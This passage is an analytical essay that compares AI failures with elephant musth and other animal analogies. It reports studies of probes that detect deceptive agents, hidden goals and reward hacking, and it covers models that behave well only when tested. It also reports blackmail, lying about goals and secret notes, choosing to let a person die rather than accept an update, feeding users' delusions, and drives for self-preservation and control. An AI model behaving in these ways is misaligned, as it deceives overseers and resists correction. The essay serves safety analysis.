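Langosco and colleagues compare evolution to a training process that rewards genetic fitness, and note that people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. On this view, the drives an animal inherits are themselves proxies that a much slower process produced. Whether a goal counts as inherited or learned then depends on which training process we mean.

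A recent experiment makes the idea concrete. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, first taught a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as either of two characters. Each question carried a label, A or B. "Alice" answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. After this stage the model chose each character about half the time. They describe such a model as a mixture:

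π = w₁π₁ + w₂π₂

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two characters' ways of responding, and w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of using each. The researchers then rewarded correct answers only on questions labeled A. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy on label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. On label B it fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were the same.

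Rewarding the model for A made it useless on B without teaching it a new way to behave. The reward raised w₁ and lowered w₂, which selected Alice's good answers along with the refusals she had inherited from the earlier stage. The state multiplier in the model of incentive salience is somewhat similar, since it also changes the balance between existing behaviors. But the multiplier returns to normal when the state passes, whereas the new balance is stored in the trained model's weights.

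Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is deliberately artificial. They planted the two characters themselves, and nobody knows whether pretraining leaves a large model with characters that are so neatly separate. Still, the result is a reason not to claim that post-training always produces a model's wrong goals. Post-training might produce them, as the biased math training did, or it might bring out something that was already there.

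Even if a model's unwanted goals come entirely from pretraining, the model still differs from an elephant in two ways. First, a developer can change what the model inherits, as Anthropic did with its stories about well-behaved AI characters, while a mahout can't change what a calf inherits. Second, no hormone strengthens the model's inherited goals while the context stays the same, so they would show up in the middle row of the table, not the bottom one.

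Developers could find out which explanation applies to a particular failure by running the model through the staged situation many times at the end of pretraining and again at several points during post-training. If the bad behavior was common at first and became rarer everywhere except in unfamiliar settings, it came from pretraining and post-training suppressed it unevenly, so the developer should widen the safety training or change the earlier data. If the behavior was absent at first and appeared partway through, the model learned it in post-training, and the developer should look for a reward that the model could earn by pursuing either of two different goals. The pretrained model would need a prompt that sets up the assistant's role, and the result might depend on the wording, so developers would have to try several wordings before trusting the answer.

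## Do AI breakdowns recur, give warning and pass, as musth does?

Keepers can plan around musth because it usually recurs, has early warning signs and ends on its own. An AI failure could have any one of these features without the others.

### Recurrence

Even in elephants, musth recurs on only a loose schedule. Of the 17 zoo bulls in which LaDue and colleagues confirmed musth over about 14 months, eight had it once, eight two or three times, and one five times. One of the Oregon bulls that Glaeser and colleagues followed had musth every year, but its starting date varied by up to three months. Some shorter hormone rises in the Oregon bulls coincided with events rather than a season. Male 3's testosterone sometimes rose around the days when females ovulated, and testosterone in Males 2 and 4 rose when other bulls were in musth.

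The closest thing to a season that anyone has proposed for a language model is a winter slowdown. In late 2023 users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some said it had been refusing to finish tasks since Thanksgiving. They wondered whether the model had learned from human writing that people work less in December, as Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said it hadn't intended the change. Such a slowdown could have a mechanism, because many AI systems put the current date in the hidden instructions that a model receives before the user's message, so the model's context changes every day.

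That December, Rob Lynch, whom CIO Dive identifies as head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the idea. He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task, telling it in the instructions that the month was either May or December, and collected 477 answers for each month. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. The p-value was about 0.0000002, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

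However, the gap was small compared with the ordinary variation between answers. The standard deviation of the lengths, calculated from the p-value, was roughly 630 characters, so a randomly chosen December answer would be longer than a randomly chosen May answer about four times in ten. CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing the result. That alone is weak evidence against the effect, because a real effect this small would produce a significant difference less than half the time in a test with 50 answers for each month.

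The bigger problem is that Lynch compared only two dates. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent open models on every date of 2024, changing only the date in the hidden instructions. A model's accuracy on its best and worst dates differed by as much as 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on school math. But the scores didn't steadily rise or fall over the year. Across 27 combinations of model and multiple-choice test, the typical correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02, where 0 means no relationship.

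That correlation can't rule out every kind of season. A slump in both January and December, at opposite ends of the year, could leave it near zero. But if models had picked up a shared winter habit from human writing, different models should have done badly on the same dates. Any two models were on the same side of their yearly averages on 51% of dates, about what chance would give. The study measured whether answers were correct, not how long they were, and it didn't include GPT-4 Turbo, so Lynch's result remains unexplained.

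Lynch's gap may have appeared because almost any two dates give different results. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) compared pairs of ordinary dates between 2024 and 2026 in six open models. Typically, 6.6% of test questions switched between right and wrong, but most of the switches canceled out, so the overall score moved by only about 2 points. The length of individual answers changed by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. When the date stayed the same, the models produced identical output. Changes in length may also cancel out in an average, so the study doesn't prove that Lynch's gap was noise of this kind. But to show a winter effect, he would have needed to test many dates from each season.

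Users can also mistake a change of model for a seasonal change in a model's behavior. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports a study that questioned Claude Sonnet 5 every day for several weeks, beginning in mid-September 2026. The model usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training data, but on six days it gave the end of August. Its comments averaged 82.5 characters on those days and 71 on the January days. They returned to their usual length on the one day in the middle of this period when it answered "January" again. The researchers suspect that users were getting a different model or configuration under the same name. A model's account of its own training isn't reliable, and the comments were also long on a few other days, but the stated date and the comment length did change together.

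AI failures recur when their triggers do. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes could misbehave at any time of year if a question mentioned the sea. If a trigger follows a calendar, the failures will too. An agent that cuts corners under deadline pressure might do so at the end of every quarter, but that pattern would come from the company's schedule, not from a cycle within the agent.

### Warning signs

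Bulls give off signs of musth that other elephants can read. According to Glaeser and colleagues, the fluid from the temples and the dribbled urine contain chemicals that advertise a bull's condition, and keepers pick up the same signs. A language model's activations don't signal its state to others in this way, and its text can look composed while a pattern such as "desperate" is strong.

Even musth produces false alarms. In LaDue and colleagues' dung samples, 19 of 51 hormone rises did not indicate musth. Keepers can avoid most of these false alarms by also looking at the bull or by waiting for a larger rise.

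Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion patterns as an early warning. It reasons that desperation can arise in many situations, whereas a list of known bad behaviors covers only the ones somebody anticipated. In the blackmail test, though, the "desperate" pattern first became active while the model was reading desperate emails from other people, so monitoring would have to distinguish the model's desperation from other people's. Anthropic also warns against training models to suppress emotional language, since this might leave the pattern in place and teach them to mask it.

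Most recent work instead uses probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, for example to tell lies from honest answers. A probe scores each case and raises an alarm above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the bad cases but also produces more false alarms, so the share caught means little without the false-alarm rate.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They then tested the probes on agents doing computer tasks. Some of the agents were also told to carry out a secret second task. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the activations for the replies "yes" and "no".

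At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe beat a language model that read the transcript. For the largest Qwen model, the probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began. The language model might have done better if it could have seen the agent's private reasoning. The agents were also following instructions when they misbehaved, so the result doesn't show how well a probe would catch an agent that went wrong by itself. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) comes closer to that case, and reports that activations often revealed reward hacking while the text still looked harmless.

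#### Testing at the wrong time

Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a model to have a hidden goal that depended on the type of customer. When the instructions described the user as a business customer, the model steered questions about computer hardware toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. When the instructions described the user as a free customer, it behaved like the original model.

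The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, with 2% false alarms. With free customers, it flagged only 2% of the same denials, no more than its false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest the character the model plays for free customers may "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, because the internal state it detects was absent at the time.

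A keeper who took blood from a bull in the wrong month would have the same problem, but keepers know that adult bulls come into musth, so they keep taking samples. A tester who didn't know that the type of customer mattered would have no reason to repeat the test with the other label. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would be even harder to catch this way, because the condition under which it misbehaves would be missing from every test.

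#### How many alarms are real?

Probes have also done poorly at detecting more ordinary dishonesty. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. It added pressure, such as a notice from someone in authority or an attachment that wouldn't open, then compared the agents' reports with what they had done. Another model judged the runs and found deception in none of Claude Opus 5's 472 runs and about 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

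They then trained a probe to recognize false claims and tested it on 332 real runs, 37 of them with such claims. It scored a run with a false claim above a run without one about 98% of the time, which sounds excellent. At the strictest threshold, though, it missed most of the false claims:

| What the probe had to catch | False alarms | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Denials of the hidden goal, business customers | 2% of honest denials | 94% |
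| The same denials, free customers | 2% of honest denials | 2% |
| Agents' false claims | 1% of neutral turns | 18.9% |
| Agents' false claims | 2% of neutral turns | 56.8% |
| Agents' false claims | 5% of neutral turns | 100% |

The last three rows count false alarms per turn, and the runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If the turns were independent, a 1% rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest runs, and a 5% rate in about 56%. So the threshold that caught every false claim might also have flagged more than half of the honest runs.

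This probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed the recorded runs, which is a little like judging whether a bull is in musth from how another elephant reacts to him. So it doesn't measure a state inside the agent either.

How often the failure happens matters as much as the error rates. If 10 out of 10,000 sessions involve a hidden goal, a probe that catches 94% of them with 2% false alarms would flag about 9 bad sessions and 200 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 22 would be real. The signs of musth are useful partly because musth is common. If a bull were in musth for a quarter of the year, and a sign with the same error rates were checked every day, about 94% of the days it appeared would be musth days.

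The probe's accuracy can also change. Zahran and colleagues trained probes to flag harmful requests to Llama 3.2 3B, set the threshold using one date in the instructions, and then changed the date. On some dates in mid-December and mid-January, the probes missed 3.7% to 4.4% of harmful requests instead of 2.4%. With the date set to 1963, they flagged 10% to 12% of harmless requests instead of about 1%. Bulls also need individual thresholds, because their testosterone at the start of musth differs so much, but the date on the keeper's calendar doesn't affect a bull's threshold.

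Further training can do more damage to probes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which probes averaged 0.376 across four models on unfamiliar kinds of text after reinforcement learning. Guessing would score 0.5, so the probes had become worse than chance, although the training hadn't targeted them. The paper argues that a score below chance doesn't prove that the model has lost the information. Either way, a developer who retrains a model should check its probes again before trusting them.

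### What passes and what stays

Musth generally ends after a bull has lost a lot of body condition. An AI failure caused by the context ends with the conversation, unless the product has saved notes from that conversation.

Such a failure is also repeatable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with seven consecutive dates in December 2025, running each test twice with randomness set as low as possible, and each date's scores were identical across the two runs. A developer can therefore replay a failure to study it. But closing the conversation does not fix the model, which is just as likely to fail if it receives the same text again.

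This makes it hard to know when a problem is over. A keeper can see that the secretions have stopped and wait a few more weeks for the testosterone to fall. With a model, a quiet period may only mean that the trigger hasn't come up. If the trigger appears in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of not including it.

A failure caused by changed weights doesn't pass on its own, even when a new conversation starts. The insecure-code models stayed misaligned until researchers trained them again. Developers have a remedy that elephant keepers lack, because they can restore the earlier weights. This works only if they have noticed the failure and traced it to the right change, and if the earlier version didn't have the same problem. To a user, replacing the weights can look like recovery. Claude Sonnet 5's odd days in September would have seemed like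 a passing mood to anyone who didn't know that the model might have changed.

The effects of an agent's actions can also outlast the conversation. Starting a new session doesn't retract an email the agent has sent, and people may still remember what it posted in public.

### One bull and many copies

Each bull comes into musth on his own schedule. The Oregon bulls had no shared season, though their musths overlapped more in some years than in others. If four bulls each spent a quarter of the year in musth, at unrelated times, all four would be in musth on about 0.4% of days. So a camp with several bulls can usually rest one and work the others.

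Copies of a model have the same weights, so the same context gives them all the same probabilities. If a message triggers bad behavior 5% of the time, and 1,000 copies receive it on the same morning, about 50 of them will misbehave. Copies usually handle different conversations and won't fail together. The danger comes from text that reaches all of them, such as a company's standing instructions, a widely shared document or the date.

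Zahran and colleagues looked for the pair of ordinary dates that made the most difference to the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B on 96 questions about following instructions. It scored 49% with one date and 73% with the other. Every copy with the same setup would have done worse on the same day.

Using a second model might help, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that different models did badly on different dates, even within the same family. But they were testing small, apparently random errors. In the PropensityBench tests, the same kinds of pressure made models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google break rules, so a second model isn't a dependable check on the first when both are under pressure. It would be worth testing whether two models fail in the same scenarios before relying on one to supervise the other.

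Shared weights do make it easier to learn from a failure. Musth varies so much from one bull to the next that Glaeser and colleagues advise keepers to monitor each bull from an early age. In contrast, a trigger found in one copy of a model works in every copy, and developers can replace all the copies with one corrected set of weights.

### Planning for failure

Keepers who work with bulls assume that training will sometimes fail. Their precautions have rough equivalents for AI systems, but some work only if people can see the dangerous state or count on it to end.

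| Keepers' precaution | Nearest AI equivalent | Must the state be visible? | Must the state be temporary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A barrier between keeper and bull all year | Permanent limits on what the model can reach | No | No |
| Familiar handlers | Using the model only for kinds of work that people have tested | No | No |
| Hormone samples and daily notes | Probes and monitors that read the text | Yes | No |
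| Chains or separation at the first signs | Stopping the session or withdrawing tools after an alarm | Yes | No, but someone must know when to lift the restriction |
| Time off work until musth ends | Pausing use of the model | Yes | Yes |

Time off is the part of musth management that applies least well to AI. Rest helps a bull because his hormones fall while he rests, but the weights of an unused model don't change. If OpenAI had paused its long-running model without retraining it or adding safeguards, the model would have come back unchanged. When a failure comes from a single conversation, starting a new one serves the same purpose as time off, without the wait.

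Familiar handlers are also a weak comparison for AI agents. Babul's two mahouts could make sure he dealt mostly with them. An agent that reads incoming email gets messages from strangers all day, and any of those messages can become part of its context. Its owner can limit it to tested kinds of work but can't choose everything it will read while doing that work.

Permanent limits transfer best because they don't depend on anyone noticing the failure in time. Keepers at the Oregon Zoo took weekly blood samples but still never went into an enclosure with a bull, so a late or misleading hormone result didn't put anyone within his reach. An agent that can't send money won't send any, whether or not a probe detects that something is wrong, but it can't pay the bills either. A mahout in a forest camp accepts more danger than a zookeeper because riding an elephant requires close contact. People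 who want an agent to do useful work face a similar trade-off, though they can make it one action at a time, for example by letting the agent draft payments that a person must approve.

Developers can also test their safeguards before a real failure, whereas keepers can't induce musth on demand to test a gate. A developer can put a copy of an agent in a sealed environment, instruct it to misbehave as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, and record what gets past the limits and monitors. A failure that nobody instructed might take a different form, so passing this test would be weaker evidence than a gate holding through several real musths.

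## What do people conclude about AI from animals that turn on their keepers?

People have reached opposite conclusions about AI by comparing it with different animals. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has compared AI to a tiger cub that may grow up to kill its owner. A few months later he proposed building AI that would care for people as a mother cares for her baby. Other writers prefer dogs, chimpanzees or prehistoric humans. Because there are so many creatures to choose from, picking one proves little, and it helps to have a way of checking what each comparison supports.

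### A test for arguments from analogy

In an argument from analogy, we know that two things are alike in some ways and that the first has a further feature, and we conclude that the second plausibly has it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in a table with two columns, one for the familiar thing and one for the thing in question. Each row shows whether the two are alike in some respect, and each column shows how one thing's features are connected, for example whether one feature causes another. The rows fall into known likenesses, known differences, and features of the familiar thing that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the other.

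Counting the likenesses isn't enough, because a likeness may be irrelevant to the conclusion. "Has the same color as" works among swans much like "has the same length as" works among lines. If two swans each match a third in color, they match each other, and the same is true of lines and length. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of the same length to do so, because the likeness between the two relations has nothing to do with why swans gather.

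Hesse therefore required the known likenesses to be causally connected to the feature being inferred. She also rejected an analogy when the second thing was known to lack something essential to the first. For example, physicists once modeled heat on the flow of a fluid, but the total quantity of a fluid stays the same as it flows, and they found that the total quantity of heat does not. Hesse thought this discovery made the analogy unacceptable.

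Her conditions may be too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in twelve other ways, though he knew of no cause that linked those twelve to the thirteenth. The philosopher Paul Bartha asks for somewhat less:

- In the familiar case, there must be a clear connection between the known likenesses and the feature being inferred.
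- There must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference between the two.

Whether a difference between two cases weakens an analogy depends on the conclusion, and some differences strengthen it. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple life once existed on Mars. Ancient Mars was probably warmer than Mars is now, and so less like Antarctica. But cold makes survival harder, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars than for Mars today.

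An analogy that passes the test may show only that an idea is worth investigating, not that it is probably true. Some of the disagreement about animals and AI comes from listeners hearing the stronger claim when a speaker meant the weaker one.

### Hinton's tiger cub

In an interview with CBS in April 2025, Hinton said that we are like somebody with a "really cute tiger cub", and should worry unless we can be very sure it won't want to kill us when it grows up. He put the chance of AI taking control at 10% to 20%, but called this a "wild guess" (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). He offered the cub as the best way to understand the situation emotionally, so he may not have meant it as an argument, but many people will hear it as one. Hesse's table shows how far the analogy holds.

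| Feature | Tiger cub | Advanced AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its keepers can mostly manage it now | Yes | Yes | Likeness |
| It will become far more powerful | Certain, if it lives | Hinton expects so | Likeness, if he is right |
| It will want things that conflict with its keepers' safety | Likely, because it inherits a predator's drives | Disputed | Unknown |
| People know what the adult is like | Yes, from many adult tigers | No | Difference |

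A grown tiger is dangerous because it combines great strength with inherited drives to hunt and fight. If AI systems keep improving, they will gain something like the tiger's strength, but more ability doesn't by itself give them a wish to do harm. The tiger cub analogy therefore supports the claim that harmless behavior in a weak system is little evidence of how a strong one will behave, but not the prediction that the strong one will attack.

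The difference in the last row doesn't clearly favor the optimist. Nobody has seen an advanced AI turn on its makers the way tigers have, but nobody has seen one prove safe either. Hinton's position suits this uncertainty because he says we should worry unless we are very sure. The burden of proof is then on whoever claims the animal is safe, and Hinton doesn't have to know what the adult will be like.

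Unlike a bull in musth, the cub also becomes dangerous as it grows and then stays dangerous. Its owner has no calm season to wait for and no earlier episode to learn from, so the best chance to act is while the cub is small.

Hinton has also given reasons to expect bad motives that don't depend on the tiger comparison, and these need to be checked separately. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton said any smart AI agent would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Both help with almost any task, and the models that chose blackmail in Anthropic's tests often reasoned this way.

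Hinton's argument from human evolution is less convincing. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he traces people's loyalty to their own tribe and nastiness toward others to millions of years of competition between warring bands of chimps. He fears that the race between companies to make the smartest AI will also produce beings that aren't nice to us. But the chimps themselves were competing, and those that fought well for their group survived, whereas the AI race is between companies, and a company whose model treated customers badly would lose them. The comparison would work better if AI agents competed directly with people or with one another for resources. A commercial race could still be dangerous because it gives companies a reason to hurry, but the comparison with chimps doesn't support that point.

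The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the premise of these comparisons. Lichtenberg reports his reply that researchers are creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings, rather than actual beings. If he is right, the third row of the table becomes a difference, since a fiction has no drives. An agent's actions could still be harmful, however, because an agent that is only playing a villain can send the email.

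### A drive that protects the weaker party

By August 2025 Hinton was using a different comparison, a mother and her baby. He argued that trying to keep a superintelligent AI submissive won't work, so developers should give it something like maternal instincts. Rogelberg quotes his reason, that a mother and her baby are "the only model we have" of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. According to *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he thinks this control works because a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for nurturing it, and above all she genuinely cares. "A lot is built into the mother," Hinton says in TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*.

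Musth and maternal care are both inherited drives affected by hormones, but musth makes a strong animal dangerous to weaker ones, while maternal care makes it protect them. So finding that a drive survives training is bad news only if the drive is harmful.

The proposal does worse on Bartha's second condition. Mothers care for babies because those that didn't left fewer descendants. Nothing comparable has made AI systems care for people, so developers would have to create the drive deliberately. *Should we align AI with maternal instinct?* makes this objection, arguing that the relationship may be worth copying but that we are very far from being able to reproduce it precisely enough. The example of mothers shows that a stronger mind can reliably look after a weaker one, but not how to build such a mind. Hinton himself complained in 2026 that hardly anyone was working on that problem.

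A baby's control over its mother is also limited. The baby can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but she decides where the family lives and what it may touch. Zhao reports that Hinton accepts this. In his analogy, people are the babies, and he expects technology executives to dislike the analogy for that reason.

A caring drive can also go wrong, because wanting to protect someone doesn't guarantee a sensible idea of what protection requires. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box in a misguided attempt to protect them. The story comes from a social media post, so it illustrates the problem but is weak evidence about how models usually behave.

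Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of his own. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes LeCun's proposal for systems whose architecture lets them act only to achieve set goals within fixed guardrails. Some guardrails would be broad, such as empathy and subservience to people, and others would be simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun calls these the AI equivalent of instincts and drives. Current models, by contrast, get their good behavior mostly from training. A narrow rule about knives is also much easier to check than a general disposition to care.

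LeCun adds that parental instincts extend to other species, so people and many animals protect helpless or cute creatures, even ones they might otherwise eat. This supports Hinton's argument, because we wouldn't be the AI's offspring. But this protection is unreliable, since many people who would bottle-feed an orphaned lamb also eat lamb.

Hinton thinks an AI with maternal instincts would keep them even if it could rewrite its own code, because most mothers wouldn't switch off their care for a child if they could. That is plausible, but the same reasoning applies to any strong motive, so an AI that cared about something else more than people would be just as reluctant to change that. If Hinton is right, developers would have to give an AI the right motive before it could rewrite its own code.

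According to Zhao, he thinks that if one AI mother goes wrong, only other AI mothers could keep her under control. For that to work, the others would have to differ from her in the relevant way. If they were copies with the same weights, whatever set her off could set them off too.

### What ordinary behavior can't reveal

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. Part of their case is that good behavior shouldn't reassure us, because an AI that deeply wants to help people and an AI with strange drives that happen to coincide with helpfulness would act alike in typical conditions. They say we have to look at strange and high-pressure situations to tell the two apart.

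The CoinRun agent proves the basic point without any animals, because no number of ordinary levels could have shown that it wasn't pursuing the coin. Unusual cases can reveal much more. Suppose you think an AI is equally likely to be of the helpful kind or the strange kind, and each behaves well in 99% of ordinary conversations. A good conversation then leaves the odds unchanged. But if the helpful kind misbehaves in 1% of stressful tests and the strange kind in 30%, a single failure in such a test makes the strange kind 30 times as likely as the helpful kind.

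With the same numbers, the odds in favor of the helpful kind rise by a factor of 0.99/0.70, or about 1.41, each time the AI passes the stressful test. After ten independent passes, they are about 32 to 1. This supports Carlsmith's complaint, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, that people who worry about AI often treat bad behavior in unusual situations as evidence that alignment is hard, without treating good behavior in unusual situations as evidence that it is easy. But the calculation assumes that the AI can't tell it is being tested. If it can, ten passes may be very little evidence that it is the helpful kind.

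Yudkowsky and Soares list many unusual cases that went badly. An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and left itself secret notes. In a hypothetical scenario constructed by Anthropic, nine of ten models chose, or at least acted out choosing, to let a person die rather than accept an update. Some chatbots have reinforced users' delusions over long conversations, although the same models readily explain that doing so is harmful.

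If Anyone Builds It suggests two explanations for the chatbots' behavior that closely match two explanations for a bull's disobedience. Deep in a long conversation, a model may temporarily lose access to knowledge it can state when asked directly, which would be like failed recall. Or it may be pursuing something else, such as a particular kind of user satisfaction, which would be more like revaluation. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by interrupting such a conversation to ask the model how it ought to respond to a deluded person. If it answered correctly and then went back to encouraging the delusion, failed recall would be an unlikely cause. The agents in PropensityBench similarly broke a rule that they could state.

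#### The birth control comparison

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI with our own ancestors. Natural selection "trained" prehistoric people to pass on their genes, and they did it quite well. Later, people invented birth control, and birth rates fell sharply. A drive that matched the goal of the training in one environment stopped matching it in another.

One difference is that modern people learn their habits in the modern world, with brains that evolution shaped long ago. A closer match for an AI that developers train and then release would be an individual who learned in one set of conditions and behaved differently in another. The bull elephant is better in this respect, because people trained Babul as a calf and the same animal later entered musth.

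Carlsmith points to another difference. Prehistoric people had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't have given them a desire for it. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human writing early in training, before developers try to shape their motives. A model can understand honesty without being honest, but training could build on that understanding to make the model want to be honest.

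He also argues that an AI has to follow instructions and refuse every opportunity to seize power, but doesn't have to share our long-term aims. An AI with strange motives might be good enough. He compares it to image-recognition software, which makes some mistakes no person would make but is often reliable enough for practical use. He adds that misbehaving models have so far mostly pursued goals that people can recognize, such as finishing a task.

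Similarly, a mahout doesn't need his bull elephant to care about hauling timber, only to refrain from crushing him. But that restraint can fail during musth, and the pressure tests suggest that an AI agent's restraint can fail too. Carlsmith's standard is easier to meet than perfect agreement with human values, but an AI must meet it in every dangerous situation it actually encounters. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to keep smarter-than-human AI from seeking power, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work. When he wrote this, he was about to join Anthropic, where he later helped write Claude's constitution.

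### Is training more like breeding?

Another reply to the birth control comparison is that training is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Unlike nature, breeders have an aim. They decide which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, much as developers choose the text a model learns from and the behavior they reward. On this view, if people had spent thousands of years breeding an intelligent species for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, its members would probably be friendly, perhaps even if they were far more capable than us. Dogs are an encouraging example of breeding for friendliness.

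Some people think AI training should work even better than breeding. A breeder has to wait for chance variation and can select only whole animals. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts every weight a little according to how the change would affect the result. It can also give a model complicated ideas that no breeder could put into a dog.

The dog comparison passes Bartha's first condition, because selection for friendly behavior is a plausible cause of friendly dogs. Whether it passes the second depends on how much breeders don't control. Along with the traits they select for, they get unintended ones, such as the breathing problems of pugs and bulldogs. A developer who rewards what people can see in a model's answers may similarly get side effects that nobody thought to check for. The developer also has much less idea of what else might vary, because training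 starts from random weights, while breeders start with an animal whose body and instincts they know fairly well.

Nobody has domesticated elephants by breeding, so a working elephant shows what taming can do without it. A guide dog is the product of both breeding and taming. The adolescent dogs that Asher and colleagues studied still became less obedient to their carers at eight months, so generations of breeding had not removed this kind of lapse. Breeding had, however, produced an animal that lapsed by not sitting when told. Part of the difference in danger is due to size, since a Labrador with a bull elephant's temper could do less damage than the elephant.

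Post-training a language model is like taming an animal, while changing the pretraining data or adding new documents is closer to changing what the animal inherits. Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AI are an encouraging example of the second approach, because they helped reduce blackmail even though they weren't about it. The remaining blackmail rate of 19% is still alarming.

Another weak point in the hopeful version of the argument is that breeders selected dogs for living with people who were cleverer than the dogs. A much cleverer dog might remain devoted to its owner and still rearrange the owner's life to suit its own preferences. More ability would put the dog's inherited attachment in conditions that breeders never tested, which is the concern Yudkowsky and Soares started with.

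### Expecting no more than from a trained animal

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025), a computer engineer at the University of Cincinnati, argues that we should expect no more from artificial general intelligence (AGI) than we do from well-behaved people and trained animals. He uses AGI to mean AI that can cope with almost any situation in its environment, as animals can. He thinks perfect alignment of such systems is impossible even in principle, so he proposes bounded alignment, in which a system's behavior is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily optimal, to almost everyone it affects.

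His main reason is that safety conflicts with usefulness. A robot that waits tables or cares for nursing home residents has to deal with surprises, so it needs to set its own subgoals and think of new ways to reach them. The same abilities would let it deceive or disobey. Without them, it would need constant instructions, which defeats the purpose of having it.

Whether the standard we apply to animals is good enough for AI depends heavily on how many systems there are. If a system takes 100 actions a day and 99.99% of them are acceptable, it does something unacceptable about once every 100 days, which many dog owners would consider excellent. A million such systems would do 10,000 unacceptable things a day. Minai expects AGI agents to number in the millions or billions, so a failure rate that is tolerable in a pet might be intolerable in them. The tolerable rate also depends on what counts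 as unacceptable, since we put up with a dog that steals a sandwich but not one that kills a child.

#### AI with built-in drives

The comparison with musth would fit best if an AI had drives of its own. Minai describes today's language models as passive, but thinks any generally intelligent agent would need drives, starting with self-preservation. He lists hunger, thirst, curiosity and the mating urge among animal drives, and says an agent's drives change with age, injury, context and learning.

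Such an agent would have the drive state that is missing from the formula for a language model, so it could act differently toward the same person in the same place as that state changed. It would satisfy Bartha's first condition far better than a language model does, because the cause of the breakdown would be present in the machine.

Suppose a delivery robot has a drive to recharge its battery. Obeying a person's order to wait has a value of 10 and going to recharge has a value of 2, as in the earlier example of the bull. As the battery runs down, a growing multiplier raises the value of recharging. Once the multiplier passes 5, the robot leaves its post even though it remembers the order. After recharging, it obeys again. Like musth, the failure would recur, come with warning signs and pass. But the robot would be closer to a hungry animal than to one in musth, because recharging makes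 up a shortage.

Unlike a mahout, the robot's designers could also cap the multiplier at 4, so that the pull of recharging never rises above 8 and an order worth 10 always outweighs it. The robot might then run out of power while waiting, but its keepers could choose to accept that nuisance. This works only if the designers know which variable to cap. If the drive had developed as the robot learned, they might have to find that variable first, as the OpenAI researchers had to search for the toxic persona feature.

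Lifelong learning would make the problem harder. Minai expects AGI agents to keep learning after release, and warns that this could gradually erase their original good behavior. Because what the agent had learned would have changed, waiting for its drives to settle would not restore that behavior.

#### Starting the training early

Minai also criticizes the current practice of training a model on an enormous amount of text and then trying to civilize it, which he compares to civilizing an adult raised by wolves. He would teach values from the beginning and in stages, much as people house-train a puppy before its choices become complicated.

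The elephants are a reason not to expect too much from early training. Mahouts tame them as calves, but the elephants still go into musth. Babul kept working with his two regular mahouts, which is somewhat more encouraging, though the reason may be daily contact rather than early training. Minai says that even deeply embedded values may fail under stress, as they do in people.

### The case against animal analogies

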